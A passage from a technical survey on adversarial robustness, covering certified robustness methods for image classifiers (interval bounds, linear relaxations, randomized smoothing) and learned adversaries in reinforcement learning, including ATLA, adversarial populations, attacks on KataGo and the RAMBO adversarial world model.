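The intervals are exact until the last line, where the lower bound of −0.8 combines y₁ = 0, which requires δ ≤ −0.5, with y₂ = 1, which requires δ = 1. No single input satisfies both conditions, but IBP does not track that the two units depend on the same δ. It therefore fails to certify this network, even though the network is robust to perturbations of any size. IBP certifies it only for ε below 0.35.

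In deeper networks, each layer adds more of these impossible combinations. A failed proof is thus no evidence of an error.

### Sloping bounds and branching

Linear relaxations recover part of the lost information by bounding each unit with a sloping line instead of a constant. For an undecided unit whose input z lies between l and u,

```
α·z  ≤  y  ≤  u·(z − l) / (u − l),        for any α from 0 to 1
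```

Letting the switch a in the mixed-integer program take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same region. In the example, the upper line gives y₂ ≤ 0.5δ + 0.5, and the lower line with α = 0.5 gives y₁ ≥ 0.5δ + 0.25. Subtracting the upper bound on y₂ from the lower bound on y₁ cancels δ, so the margin is at least −0.25 + 0.2 = −0.05. This bound is far better than −0.8, but it is still negative and so not a proof, and no other α gives a better one.

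Branch-and-bound completes the proof by splitting the problem into cases. If the second unit is off, y₂ is zero and the margin is at least 0.2. If it is on, δ is at least 0, so the first unit is on too and the margin is 0.7. The margin is positive in both cases, which proves robustness. On a real network, the verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found an actual error, or run out of time.

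Verification methods that don't branch can greatly underestimate a network's robustness. On small MNIST networks not trained for verification, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best of several conservative methods certified less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. At that ratio, a network robust to changes of 0.1 per pixel would be certified for only about 0.05.

### Training for a provable bound

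Gowal and colleagues use the interval bound in training. They set the correct class's score to its lower bound and all other scores to their upper bounds, then compute the usual loss from those scores. The worst-case loss never exceeds this IBP loss, so training cannot lower the IBP loss just by making errors harder to find, as it can when the loss comes from a weak attack.

Training on interval bounds lowers accuracy, because the network must become simple enough for crude intervals to bound its outputs closely. Gowal and colleagues started with ε = 0 and raised it slowly to keep training stable. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they raised certified accuracy from the previous best of 21.8% to 32.0%, using bounds that take only about as much computation as two forward passes. Later work found that training on tighter linear relaxations usually works worse than training on intervals. One explanation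 is that the tighter bounds make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimize.

Current methods mix the two approaches. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which minimizes a weighted sum of the IBP loss and a second term computed on PGD examples. The second term pulls the network's output on each attacked image towards the output of a PGD-trained "teacher" network on the clean image. The sum is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so the guarantee comes entirely from a verifier that runs after training.

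Another approach limits the network's Lipschitz constant L, the most its scores can change per unit of change in the input. If perturbations are measured by Euclidean length, the prediction cannot change within a distance of m/(√2·L), where m is now the top score's lead over the runner-up. Computing this distance takes one forward pass. Brau and colleagues show that a large lead means little when L is unknown. Around one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with a limited Lipschitz constant was certified to 0.24.

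### Randomized smoothing

All these methods have to analyse the network's internals. Randomized smoothing needs only its answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a new one, g, which returns the class that f gives most often when normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ is added to every input value. Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent class under that noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every change whose total length is below

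```
R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )
```

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the radius is at least σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

With two classes, the proof is based on the classifier whose probability of returning class A would fall the most when the input moves by δ. This classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and after the move it still returns class A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). That probability exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). Because such a classifier could exist, no one can prove a larger radius from the two class probabilities alone.

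The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g. The original network f may be as vulnerable to adversarial inputs as before, so the guarantee requires deploying g and classifying many noisy copies of each input.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the guarantee is statistical. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a typical setup, which uses 100 noisy copies of the input to select the class and another 10,000 to compute a lower bound on p_A. This bound is wrong with probability at most 0.001. If the bound is below one half, the classifier abstains. Over 10,000 test images, this error rate allows about ten false certificates on average.

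The number of copies sampled also limits the certified radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.9993, which certifies a radius of 3.2σ. Certifying 4σ takes roughly 100,000 copies, according to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023).

Smoothing works well for limits on a perturbation's L2 norm but poorly for limits on the change to each pixel. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.74, so a smoothing certificate needs at least that radius to cover all changes within the usual per-pixel limit. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 44.3% at a radius of 0.75, but only 12.5% at 2.0.

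### Certified and attack-measured accuracy

Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack and a branch-and-bound verifier on the same networks, a teacher from ordinary PGD training and a student produced by AD-CERT. Both tests used the same limits on how much each pixel could change.

| Test | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
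| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

For the student at 8/255, the true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, so AutoAttack missed errors on at most 0.85% of the images. The proofs barely narrow the range for the teacher. Melis and colleagues tried ten images per teacher, with 1,000 seconds for each, and verified none. With so few images, that result would not be surprising even if the verifier could verify a fifth of all images.

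Training the student for proofs lowers its clean accuracy by 20 points and its accuracy under attack at 8/255 by five points. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely the teacher's 42% is to be badly wrong. Nothing in the table suggests that it is, but the close agreement on the student is weak evidence about the teacher, because training for proofs also makes a network easier to attack thoroughly.

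The best certified and empirical accuracies are much further apart. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the highest certified accuracy in Melis and colleagues' comparison is 40.4%, from SortNet, a network with a limited Lipschitz constant. The highest accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.3%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Even Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network has 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is higher than SortNet's certified accuracy.

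The gap is similar when the limit is on the perturbation's total length. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certifies 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a length of 108/255, or 0.42, while Bunzel lists 87.3% accuracy under attack at the slightly harder limit of 0.5. On ImageNet, at a length of 1, *LipNeXt* certifies 22.4% of images with a two-billion-parameter network. Cohen and colleagues reached 37% in 2019 with smoothing, though their guarantee is statistical rather than certain.

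The 40.4% and 75.3% figures describe different networks, so the 35-point gap between them does not measure the errors that AutoAttack missed. The higher-scoring network may be robust on most of the images in that gap, even if no current verifier can prove it. Bounding the missed errors requires both a proof and an attack on the same network, and no such proof exists for the leading networks.

### What a certificate leaves out

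A certificate covers only the perturbation set it was computed for. A certificate for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel does not cover a change of 9/255, a slight rotation of the image, or a single pixel turned from black to white. Tjeng and colleagues' method can handle other sets that linear inequalities describe, but the user has to choose the set before running it.

A certificate also shows only that a prediction is stable, so a wrong prediction can be certified. If the network confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, the verifier may prove that it does so for every input in the box. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because the test images have known labels. A deployed system has no label for a new image, so a certified prediction may still be wrong.

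The theorems behind verified bounds assume exact real arithmetic, but verifiers round their calculations. Brau and colleagues describe a published certifier that reported 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust to perturbations of length up to 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on an even larger share. In a related flaw, several methods based on Lipschitz constants estimate the constant with an iteration that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large. Using an iteration that approaches from above removes this error.

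## Learned adversaries in reinforcement learning

A classifier's answer to one image has no effect on the next image. A robot or a game-playing program makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and each one changes what it faces next. Reinforcement learning trains such a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At every step the agent observes the state of its environment, and its policy π picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward r. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, in which a discount factor γ usually makes later rewards count for less:

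```
J(π) = average of  r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …          γ from 0 to 1
```

A robust agent has to keep its return high while an adversary ν interferes. The adversary may falsify each observed value by up to ε, or it may push the robot with small forces of its own. (It can also be a complete model of the environment, a case that comes later.) The training problem has the same nested form as adversarial training, with the signs reversed:

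```
maximize over π:   min J(π, ν)
                    ν
```

As with robust accuracy, testing an agent against a particular adversary gives only an upper bound on its worst-case return. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's exploitability as the highest worst-case return any policy could achieve minus the agent's own worst-case return. Both terms contain the inner minimization, so nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a large agent.

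*Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) proves that its algorithm finds a policy with nearly the best possible worst-case return. The proof assumes that the max-min problem can be solved for a known system, but the paper's implementation trains both players with gradient steps, which may not solve it.

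### Why the attacker has to learn

PGD can attack a classifier because the loss is a differentiable function of the image. In reinforcement learning, a false observation may reduce an agent's reward many steps later, and the attacker usually cannot differentiate through the environment over those steps.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, use a result that turns the attack into a reinforcement-learning problem of its own. From the adversary's point of view, a fixed agent is just part of the environment. The adversary sees the true state s and chooses a false observation ŝ from the allowed set. The agent acts on ŝ, the environment moves on from s, and the adversary receives the agent's reward with its sign reversed. The probability of reaching the next state s′ is

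```
p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ  π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a)
                a
```

The sum runs over the agent's possible actions a, so only s and ŝ matter to the adversary. The adversary faces an ordinary decision problem, and under mild conditions this problem has an optimal solution, which is the worst possible adversary for that agent. This result requires the agent to stay fixed and have no memory.

In a small grid world, standard methods solve this problem exactly. An adversary that could shift the agent's observed position by one cell repeatedly sent an otherwise perfect agent into a trap. The agent had no neural network, so the weakness was in the policy itself.

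For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network as the adversary, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. From then on, they put "optimal" in quotation marks because this training may not find the best adversary. The table shows the average return of two agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, at ε = 0.15. The second agent was trained with a penalty for changing its action when the observation changes slightly.

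| Attack | Plain PPO | PPO with smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,117 | 3,632 |
| Gradients of a value estimate | 5,761 | 3,589 |
| Random noise | 5,486 | 3,619 |
| Largest immediate change of action | 1,836 | 3,624 |
| Snooping (black-box) | 1,637 | 3,616 |
| Robust Sarsa (learned value function) | 489 | 3,283 |
| Learned adversary | −660 | 3,028 |

Plain PPO keeps four-fifths of its return under the first gradient attack, but the learned adversary makes the agent run backwards. An evaluator who stopped at the gradient attack would have overestimated PPO's robustness.

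This adversary needs to run the agent but does not need its gradients, so masking the agent's gradients with respect to the observation cannot defeat it. The inner search still follows a gradient of the return with respect to the adversary's own weights, estimated from noisy trial runs, and it can stop at a local minimum.

### Training agent and adversary in turn

Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) in 2017. Their adversary applies forces to selected joints of a simulated robot, and the agent and the adversary take turns learning. Zhang and colleagues applied the same scheme to false observations and called it alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA):

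```
repeat:
    run π against the fixed ν, then update π to raise the return
    run ν against the fixed π, then update ν to lower the return
```

In the ATLA experiments, the agent and the adversary each make one update per round. Unlike PGD, which starts a new search on every image using the current weights, the adversary continues from where its updates against earlier versions of the agent left it. The agent always changes again before this search is finished.

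Zhang and colleagues tested the results with hundreds of adversaries per agent. They trained 21 agents for each method and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives its lowest average return on four simulated robots:

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| Trained on a weak gradient attack | 291 | 733 | −672 | 447 |
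| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, training on the weak attack gave a lower worst-case return than no adversarial training. Memory helps because a falsified observation hides the true state, which the agent can partly reconstruct from earlier steps. The penalty matters most on Ant and HalfCheetah, which is relevant when other researchers test ATLA without it.

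### Swapping adversaries between training runs

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, checked the inner search by training several agent-adversary pairs that differed only in the random seed, then testing each agent against the adversaries from the other runs, with 20 trials per pairing. Each adversary added its own action to the agent's, with at most a quarter of the agent's strength.

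Each agent earned a high return against its own adversary and a very low one against an adversary from any other run. A researcher would normally report the high return at the end of training. Agents trained against three adversaries at once maintained their performance against adversaries from other runs.

Like a stronger attack on a classifier, the swap gives a lower bound on what the inner search missed. If adversary ν₂ from another run hurts agent π₁ more than its own adversary ν₁ does, the shortfall is at least

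```
J(π₁, ν₁) − J(π₁, ν₂)
```

Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that training had reached a poor local optimum, but their own example suggests another cause. In it, a robot walks east while the adversary supplies a wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and a south wind then knocks it over. The adversary would do best to pick a direction at random and keep it for the whole run. The usual adversary network cannot do this, because it draws fresh noise at every step and the gusts cancel out. Training could then alternate between the two winds without settling, even if each inner search were perfect. A complete search against the final agent would still have exposed its weakness, so the reported return was too high under either explanation.

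The success with three adversaries is less certain. Each result in that test is an average over the three adversaries from another run, which could hide one that does serious damage. The three also share the training data that a single adversary would otherwise have had to itself, so they may simply be weaker. Vinitsky and colleagues raise this possibility and answer it with a different test, in which they change the friction of various body parts. The table gives average returns over eight such changes and ten training runs:

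| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random mass and friction in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Agents trained against three adversaries get higher returns than agents trained against one on every robot, though only slightly higher on Ant. The gain on Hopper comes mostly from five of the eight changed conditions, where the return is above 2,000. On the other three it is about 600, compared with about 500 for agents trained against one. These results are also averages over conditions that were not chosen to be as harmful as possible, so they are weak evidence about worst-case return. Training a new adversary against each finished agent would have tested that more directly.

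Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, object that averaging over a population gives too little weight to its most harmful member, so they train the agent on the average over the worst k adversaries. They also try to prove that a modest number of adversaries is enough to approximate the inner minimum, but the argument is weak. One theorem, as stated, bounds the required number from below, which does not show that few are enough. The other assumes that the chance of drawing an adversary within distance ε of the best one shrinks only in proportion to ε, whereas for an adversary network with d weights one would expect it to shrink like ε^d.

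### A game in which the adversary gets stuck

A game with two numbers shows how alternating gradient steps can settle on a false result. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, let the agent choose θ and the adversary choose ω, both between −2 and 2, with the return

```
f(θ, ω) = θω − θ²ω²
```

The robust choice is θ = 0, which guarantees a return of 0. Now take θ = 0.5 and ω = 1. The return is 0.25, and both gradients are zero:

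```
∂f/∂θ = ω − 2θω² = 1 − 1 = 0
∂f/∂ω = θ − 2θ²ω = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0
```

Training stops here with a return that looks better than the robust one, but the adversary could lower the return to −2 by choosing ω = −2. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that if the two players start with θω above 0.5 and follow their gradients continuously, they always end at a false resting point of this kind.

The adversary is at the worst possible point for it, since ω = 1 gives the highest return of any ω when θ = 0.5. If we freeze the agent at θ = 0.5 and restart the adversary at random, the adversary descends to ω = −2 from three-quarters of the starting points. A new search against the finished agent therefore easily reveals the error. Kamalaruban and colleagues add random noise to both players' updates, which lets the players leave such points during training.

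### Replacing the attacker with a bound

Instead of training an adversary, some methods use the output bounds that verifiers compute. These bounds contain every action that a false observation within ε of the true state could make the agent take.

Radial, a method from 2021, puts the bounds into the agent's training loss. The loss assumes that false observations make good actions as unlikely, and bad actions as likely, as the bounds allow. As with interval training for classifiers, the agent cannot lower this loss just by making attacks harder to find. But Radial treats each step separately, so it can fail to account for a small mistake that leads to disaster later.

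Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, designed WocaR-RL to take the later steps into account. It learns the worst-case value Q of taking action a in state s:

```
Q(s, a) = average of  r + γ · min Q(s′, a′)
                           a′ in A(s′)
```

A(s′) is the set of actions that the adversary could induce in the next state. The exact solution of this equation is the true worst-case return. Verifiers supply a set somewhat larger than A(s′), which lowers the minimum, so the result is a valid lower bound. In practice, a neural network learns Q from samples, and for continuous actions, the search for the minimum uses 50 gradient steps. Both are approximations, so the estimate that guides training is no longer a bound.

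Liang and colleagues gave a good reason for avoiding learned attackers. Such attackers may not converge, so an agent's measured return can be "overly optimistic". Their example is an agent trained with PA-ATLA, a variant of ATLA in which the adversary picks a harmful action and then uses one FGSM step to find an observation that induces it. On Walker2d, this agent learned to hop on one leg, which they took as a possible sign of overfitting to that attacker. They reported that WocaR-RL's worst-case return on Walker2d was 20% higher than the PA-ATLA agent's.

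### 2,328 attackers per agent

A learned attacker has its own settings, such as its learning rate, and a poor choice can make it useless. To test how much this matters, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, where earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. They ran 776 combinations of settings across three kinds of attack, each with three random seeds. Testing six defences took about 8,292 CPU-hours for each robot.

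For each of the six defences, Andam and colleagues listed the strongest 5% of 432 settings for PA-AD, the kind of adversary that PA-ATLA trains against, and the lists had little in common. A researcher who reuses settings that broke an older defence may therefore be running a weak attack on the new one. Trying only a few settings is also risky. If 1% of settings break an agent, 30 random choices have a 26% chance of including one of them, and 200 have an 87% chance.

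The table gives each defence's return without an attack and under the most harmful attacker. SA-Reg is the smoothness penalty alone, SA-ATLA is ATLA with the adversary described above, and Advis is Andam and colleagues' method.

| Method | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, worst | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, worst | Walker2d, no attack | Walker2d, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
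| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

On HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL has the highest return without an attack but the lowest under attack. Radial loses less than 1% of its return to the attack. That figure is somewhat credible because Radial uses output bounds, though nobody has proved a bound on the return itself. Radial's robustness does not carry over to Hopper, where it loses three-quarters of its return.

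These figures do not refute the original papers, because Andam and colleagues rewrote every method from scratch and left out the smoothness penalty that WocaR-RL and the best versions of ATLA normally include. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding that penalty to ATLA with memory nearly doubled the worst-case return on HalfCheetah and raised it fivefold on Ant. The −89 is therefore a result for WocaR-RL without its usual penalty. The plain version of ATLA can be roughly compared across the two studies. On HalfCheetah, its return without an attack was about 5,400 in both, but its return under attack was 2,170 in 2021 and 343 in 2026. The larger number of attackers in 2026 may explain part of this difference, but the code and the simulator version also changed.

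Advis also had an advantage in the comparison, since its designers ran it and Advis trained with five parallel environments while the others had two. On Walker2d, Advis does better on average over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but SA-Reg does better over larger shares, so Advis is the better choice only for someone who cares about the most extreme attacks.

### Masked gradients or a badly tuned adversary

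Gradient masking in the strict sense can affect only attacks that use the agent's gradients. PA-AD uses them in its FGSM step, but SA-RL, the adversary that SA-ATLA trains against, does not. If the agents had learned to mask their gradients, SA-RL should do clearly better than PA-AD.

In Andam and colleagues' results, SA-RL produced a lower return than PA-AD in 12 of the 18 combinations of method and robot, with fewer than half as many attackers. This resembles a familiar warning sign of gradient masking, in which a black-box attack beats a white-box one. However, most of the gaps are small compared with the variation between episodes, and a crude FGSM step or poor settings in PA-AD would produce the same pattern. Robust Sarsa, with the fewest attackers, was the strongest in ten cases, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one, although Liang and colleagues had called PA-AD the strongest existing attack.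 Bad tuning explains these results at least as well as masking does. Rerunning PA-AD with many-step PGD instead of FGSM would help distinguish the two explanations.

Andam and colleagues did find one case in which the gradient really was useless. SA-Reg searches for the false observation that changes the agent's choice of action the most:

```
max  D( π(·|s), π(·|s̃) )
s̃ within ε of s
```

The difference D has its minimum, zero, at s̃ = s, so its gradient is also zero there and a search that starts at the true observation has no direction to follow. The inner search in TRADES has the same flat spot at the clean image. The published method avoids this by adding random noise to each step, but a bug in the original code made the steps tiny early in training, when ε is still small, and most later codebases inherited the bug. In Andam and colleagues' tests, a method that takes one step from a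 random starting direction found larger changes than ten steps of the noisy search. This failure comes from the search rather than the agent, and a better starting point fixes it.

### Control problems with an exact inner search

In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the actions, and the costs are squares. The worst adversary for a fixed linear controller then has an exact formula, which removes any doubt about the quality of the inner search. Take a system with a single number x as its state:

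```
next x = 1.2·x + u + w
agent:      u = −k·x,   pays x² + u² at every step
adversary:  chooses w,  gains what the agent pays, minus 10·w²
```

For a fixed k, the adversary's largest total gain from state x is p·x², where p is the smaller solution of

```
p = 1 + k² + 10·c²·p / (10 − p),      c = 1.2 − k
```

When k = 1, p is 2.11 with an adversary and 2.08 without one. When k = 0.5, the agent still brings x back to zero without an adversary, and p is 2.45. With an adversary, however, the equation has no real solution, so the adversary can raise the cost without limit. A small change to the policy can therefore make a finite worst-case cost infinite.

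Zhang, Hu and Başar's *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* re-examined RARL in this setting in 2020 and found that greedy alternation between the players can easily destabilize the system. The one-number system shows how. Suppose the adversary starts with w = −1.2x. This cancels the system's growth, so the agent's best reply is k = 0, which means doing nothing. Once the adversary stops cancelling the growth, x grows by 20% at every step. The agent's reply was already optimal against the adversary it faced, so a more precise search by either player would not have prevented this.

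Zhang, Hu and Başar instead use two nested loops, which keep the controller able to withstand the adversary throughout training. Strengthening the adversary is therefore not enough to fix an unfinished inner search. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) warn in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that on systems that are hard to stabilize, an adversary that is too strong can disrupt training and even make the final policy less robust.

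### Go programs and new opponents

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tested a learned adversary at much larger scale, in the board game Go. The adversary defeats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. One of the researchers learned to win this way without a computer. KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from such positions.

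Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Their adversaries could query KataGo's network but could not compute gradients through it. The defended KataGo never lost to the original adversary. After further training against the defended program, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variation of the same attack.

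They then ran nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo practised until its win rate against the latest adversary stopped rising, and the adversary then trained against the improved program. This comes much closer to a complete inner search than the single updates in ATLA. The program learned to beat each adversary it had trained against in over 95% of games, but the final version was still vulnerable:

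| Opponent of the final program | Positions searched per move | Games the adversary won | Adversary's training, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New adversary, trained separately | 512 | 81% | under 5% |

The new adversary also used a ring, but with a different shape. People find all these variations about equally easy to defend against, but the program had learned to handle only the ones it had trained against. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer did not remove the weakness either.

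Most of this is a failure to generalize. The inner search kept finding real errors and the outer update corrected them, but the corrections did not extend to similar positions. The exceptions are three intermediate programs, from rounds five, six and eight, which lost few games to the adversaries trained against them and so appeared more robust than the final program. The ninth adversary beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs looked robust only because the earlier adversaries had become stuck in local minima.

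Nine rounds of training do not seem to have made the program's errors much harder to find when it searches little. The new adversary learned to beat the final program at 256 positions per move sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat undefended KataGo. The new adversary had a head start, though, because its training began from an early version of the original. At higher search levels, the final program was harder to attack than undefended KataGo, so the training had given it some protection.

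## World models trained to be adversarial

An adversary can also control the whole environment instead of adding small forces or false observations. This matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset of past actions and their results and cannot try new actions. A planner can train a world model on the dataset, which is a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action, and then train a policy inside that model. But the model is unreliable in situations the dataset doesn't cover, and a policy trained for high return drifts towards situations where the model overestimates that return. Researchers call this model exploitation.

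*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) tests an adversarially trained world model on a toy problem. The agent picks an action between −1 and 1, the action determines the next state, and higher states earn more. The dataset contains only actions between −0.3 and 0.3. An ordinary model fitted to this dataset predicts the best outcome for an action near 1, well outside that range, and the policy chooses that action. RAMBO instead trains the model to predict bad outcomes where this is consistent with the data. The policy then settles near 0.3, the best action in the dataset.

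### The max-min problem and its guarantee

RAMBO starts from a problem that Masatoshi Uehara and Wen Sun had formulated, which is to find the policy with the best return in the worst world model consistent with the data:

```
maximize over π:    min J(π, M)
                  M in U

U = all models M for which the average of  TV( M, M̂ )²  over the dataset is at most ξ
```

J(π, M) is the return of policy π in model M, and M̂ is the model that fits the dataset best. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. U is the uncertainty set, and ξ sets its size. Because ξ limits only an average over the dataset, the adversary can concentrate its changes on a small part of the data. With ξ = 0.01, a model can disagree completely with M̂ on 1% of the dataset if it agrees with M̂ on the rest.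 U does not constrain the model outside the dataset.

The basic guarantee takes one line. If the true environment T belongs to U, then T is one of the models in the minimum, so

```
min J(π, M)  ≤  J(π, T)        for every policy π
M in U
```

The worst-case value is therefore a lower bound on the true return. Rigter and colleagues state that this bound holds with probability 1 − δ, since an unrepresentative dataset can leave T outside U.

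A second theorem by Uehara and Sun compares the exact solution π̂ with any other policy π*:

```
J(π*, T) − J(π̂, T)  ≤  c · √C / (1 − γ)² · √(estimation error)
```

The coefficient C is large when π* often visits situations that are rare in the dataset, so the bound is useful only for comparing the planner with policies that the data cover well. The bound is loose in practice because RAMBO uses a discount factor γ of 0.99, which makes 1/(1 − γ)² equal to 10,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when its other factors multiply to less than 0.01.

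Both results concern the exact minimum. In practice, a search stops at some model M′ in U, and J(π, M′) is at least the minimum, as in the inequality for classifiers with the sign reversed. The true return is also at least the minimum but may be smaller than J(π, M′), so the return in an approximately worst model need not be a lower bound on the true return.

### A search that misses one model

Suppose the data leave three possible models, and the planner has to choose between two policies:

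| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Return in model 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An exact search finds a worst case of 1 for A and 5 for B, so the planner picks B and reports a value of 5. If the search misses the third model when it examines A, the planner compares 8 for A with 5 for B, picks A and reports 8, although A may earn only 1. Missing the third model when examining B would have done no harm, because B also earns 5 in the second model.

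The planner is likely to run into such failures because it picks the policy with the highest estimated value, which is the true worst case plus the search error. The error is never negative, so a large error raises a policy's ranking as much as real robustness does. If the search fails on only 1% of policies, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure among 100 independent candidates, and a chance above 99% among 500. Good average performance by the search therefore offers little protection. A limit on the error that holds for every policy would help. If the error never exceeds η, the chosen policy's worst case is within η of the best possible. In this example, the error on A is 7, and the planner loses 4.

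When a planner trains one policy by gradient steps, its updates can improve the policy's estimated value without improving the worst case, as with a classifier, even though the planner doesn't compare finished candidates.

### RAMBO's approximations

RAMBO first trains seven networks on the dataset and keeps the five that predict held-out transitions best. It then repeats the following steps 2,000 times:

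1. Start from states in the dataset, run the current policy in the model for two or five steps, and store the simulated transitions.
2. Update the policy and its value estimates 1,000 times, on batches that are half real and half simulated.
3. Update the model 1,000 times to lower the loss below.

```
model loss  =  λ · J(π, M)  −  average over the dataset of  log M(s′, r | s, a)

gradient of J  =  average of  ( r + γ·V(s′) − Q(s, a) ) · ∇ log M(s′, r | s, a)
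```

V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s. The bracket is positive when a simulated outcome is better than the agent expected. Lowering J makes such outcomes less likely in the model and worse-than-expected ones more likely.

Each part of this procedure departs from the theory. Each round updates the world model from the previous round, as ATLA does with its adversary, instead of searching from scratch for the worst model for the current policy.

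The search also relies on the agent's value estimates. These come from both real transitions and transitions simulated by several recent versions of the model, so they are not the policy's values in any single environment. If V is too high for a dangerous state, the gradient does not train the model to send the agent there. If V is the same for all next states, the model can lower the return only through the predicted reward. The effect on the search resembles gradient masking, but the cause is a poor estimate of the objective.

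The last two departures concern the uncertainty set U. In the exact treatment, the weight on the constraint rises or falls until the model lies inside U. RAMBO fixes the weight λ in advance, usually at 0.0003, and replaces the distance from M̂ with the likelihood of the data. Both terms keep the model close to the dataset, but the likelihood term doesn't correspond to any particular ξ. RAMBO also never checks whether the final model belongs to U, so the lower-bound guarantee doesn't apply to the value it computes. Rigter and colleagues fairly describe the algorithm as an approximate solution, but it differs substantially from the exact one.

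### What the adversarial updates contribute

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on twelve datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark, with four datasets for each of three simulated robots. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. RAMBO's scores totaled 826 with adversarial updates and 694 without them.

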